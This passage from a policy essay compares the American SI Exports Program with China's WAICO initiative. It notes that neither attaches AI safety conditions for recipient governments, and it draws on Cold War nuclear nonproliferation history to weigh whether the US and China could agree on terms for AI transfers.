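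Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the department chose the first 33 groups. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, since the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", with faster export reviews and priority referrals for government finance. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support with single deals that don't include every layer.

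Governments and companies join this programme by buying a package rather than by signing a treaty. Their obligations come from the sales contract and from American export licences, which can restrict who uses the chips and for what. The nearest equivalent to a treaty signature so far may be something like Chile's non-binding memorandum with OpenAI. When the department chooses packages, it considers export controls, cybersecurity and the goals of the executive order. None of its listed criteria concerns what the buyer's government will do about dangerous AI.

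### China's offer

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

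The agreement sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, says WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and try to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its objectives also include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Xinhua mentions no duty to test models, admit inspectors or give up any use of AI. On that description, WAICO resembles the part of the IAEA that spreads nuclear technology much more than the part that inspects it.

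In a speech the next day, President Xi Jinping promised that over five years China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use its "Mazu" system for predicting dangerous weather, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

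These offers are useful but fairly small. A thousand training places a year would be fewer than eight for each of some 130 developing countries. The US Atomic Energy Commission had taught a similar number of foreigners in total by 1959. The weather system may matter more to a country with frequent cyclones, and it is the kind of low-risk, specialised application that Dennis and colleagues suggested starting with. Xi made the offer to developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join WAICO to benefit.

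China's largest contribution is probably the open-weight models its companies publish, which WAICO cannot withhold from a member that behaves badly. These models also come with some Chinese influence, because Chinese law requires public AI services to respect official limits on political speech, and developers may build those limits into a model. A user who has the weights can often remove those limits with further training.

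According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. That message appeals to governments that Washington had recently placed in a second tier. It also brings China influence, although nobody can yet say whether members will support China's positions elsewhere. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members, also buy American technology, and Washington tightened chip licensing for them and other countries in November.

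### Safety or market share?

Neither government makes its help depend on a recipient's promise to regulate frontier AI.

| Offer | What a country can get | What it has to accept | AI safety duties for its government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule (scrapped in 2025) | A set number of advanced chips, more with an agreement | Export controls; strict security for the largest buyers | None |
| American SI Exports Program | A package of chips, models and services, at a price | Mostly American hardware, no Chinese partners, export licences | None among the selection criteria |
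| WAICO and Xi's pledges | Training, regional centres, weather warnings | General principles, for members | None in Xinhua's account |
| Chinese open-weight models | The weights | At most, a commercial licence | None |

American officials are open about the competition. In its call for proposals, the Department of Commerce considers the case for a package generally stronger where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Those buyers have the most alternatives, so a supplier can ask the least of them. David Fogel, a Commerce official, called AI exports "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Another official, William Kimmitt, said in a Commerce statement that he hoped the world's AI infrastructure would rest on American "technology, standards, and values".

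American technology can still make a recipient safer. A hosted model comes with the provider's filters and records, and the packages have to include cybersecurity measures. A country that buys a package may therefore be better protected than one that downloads a model and runs it without any safeguards. But this protection lasts only as long as the contract, and the buyer's government has promised nothing about AI systems it gets elsewhere.

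Competition explains only part of the missing safety conditions. American models lead by a few months and the alternative is free, so a supplier can ask for little in return. But China is a long way behind on the best chips, which gives the United States more bargaining power. If a recipient values the rival's offer at 1 and the American one at 10, the United States can impose conditions that reduce the value of its offer by up to 9. It used that bargaining power in its deal with the UAE, but not to require safety testing.

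The supplier's government also gets nothing from the buyer in return for a sale that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not let it become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. They have a point, but a government practising statecraft could demand even more loyalty from buyers without asking them for any more safety.

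Competition often benefits recipients. A country can train its engineers in China, buy American chips and run whichever model is cheapest. India combined suppliers in a similar way for its CIRUS reactor. Many governments want this independence from any single supplier in AI, but it makes a safety bargain harder to enforce.

### Could the rivals agree on terms?

Rival suppliers have agreed on limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence by offering civilian nuclear help, but by the 1960s both had reasons to fear more nuclear-armed states. Moscow was especially worried about a West German bomb, and it had helped China's weapons programme before the two countries fell out. In 1963 the Soviet Union stopped opposing IAEA safeguards, and the following year the agency extended them to large reactors. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of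 the NPT. The Soviet Union also generally took back the used fuel from reactors it supplied in Eastern Europe, so the agreement did not depend on the United States having the stricter export policy.

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI less often. They met in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can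 Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

The new talks began to produce results in September. On the 20th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each side warn the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the American one used "SI" where the Chinese one used "AI".

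Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

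Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, which goes further than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. He also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

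So far the talks resemble the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 more than the NPT or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side sells or gives to other countries. To limit those transfers, the two governments would have to agree on terms for third countries, such as which tests a model must pass before a company exports it or publishes its weights. Brookings lists open-source models and chip controls among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

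The United States is coordinating with other suppliers, but not with China, its main rival. In November it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology in AI supply chains, under an American-led initiative called Pax Silica. The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Pax Silica is closer to COCOM, the Western export-control committee, than to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included the Soviet Union from the start. Such a group can restrict chips because its members make most of what China needs, but it can't stop a country from downloading a Chinese model.

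AI suppliers would also give up more by agreeing to restraint than the superpowers did under the NPT. By the late 1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to sell anyone a bomb, so each gave up little by promising not to. But the frontier models that AI companies want to sell are the same ones that might be dangerous. Chinese developers use open releases to win users abroad, and American officials see their country's lead in AI as a safeguard. Each government would be asking its companies to give up customers in return for a promise from the other government that would be hard to verify.

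But both countries are exposed to some of the same dangers. A criminal group can use a Chinese open-weight model against a Chinese bank, or an American model against an American hospital, and a pathogen would not stay in the country where someone made it. Experts interviewed for Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the rivalry. If both countries barred their companies from releasing models able to give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, most of the market would still be open to competition.

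Even that would need shared definitions. The nuclear exporters had to list the equipment their rules covered, and some of them finished a first version in 1974, before the London meetings began. AI has no such list. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the first US-China meeting to attempt something as basic as defining a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.
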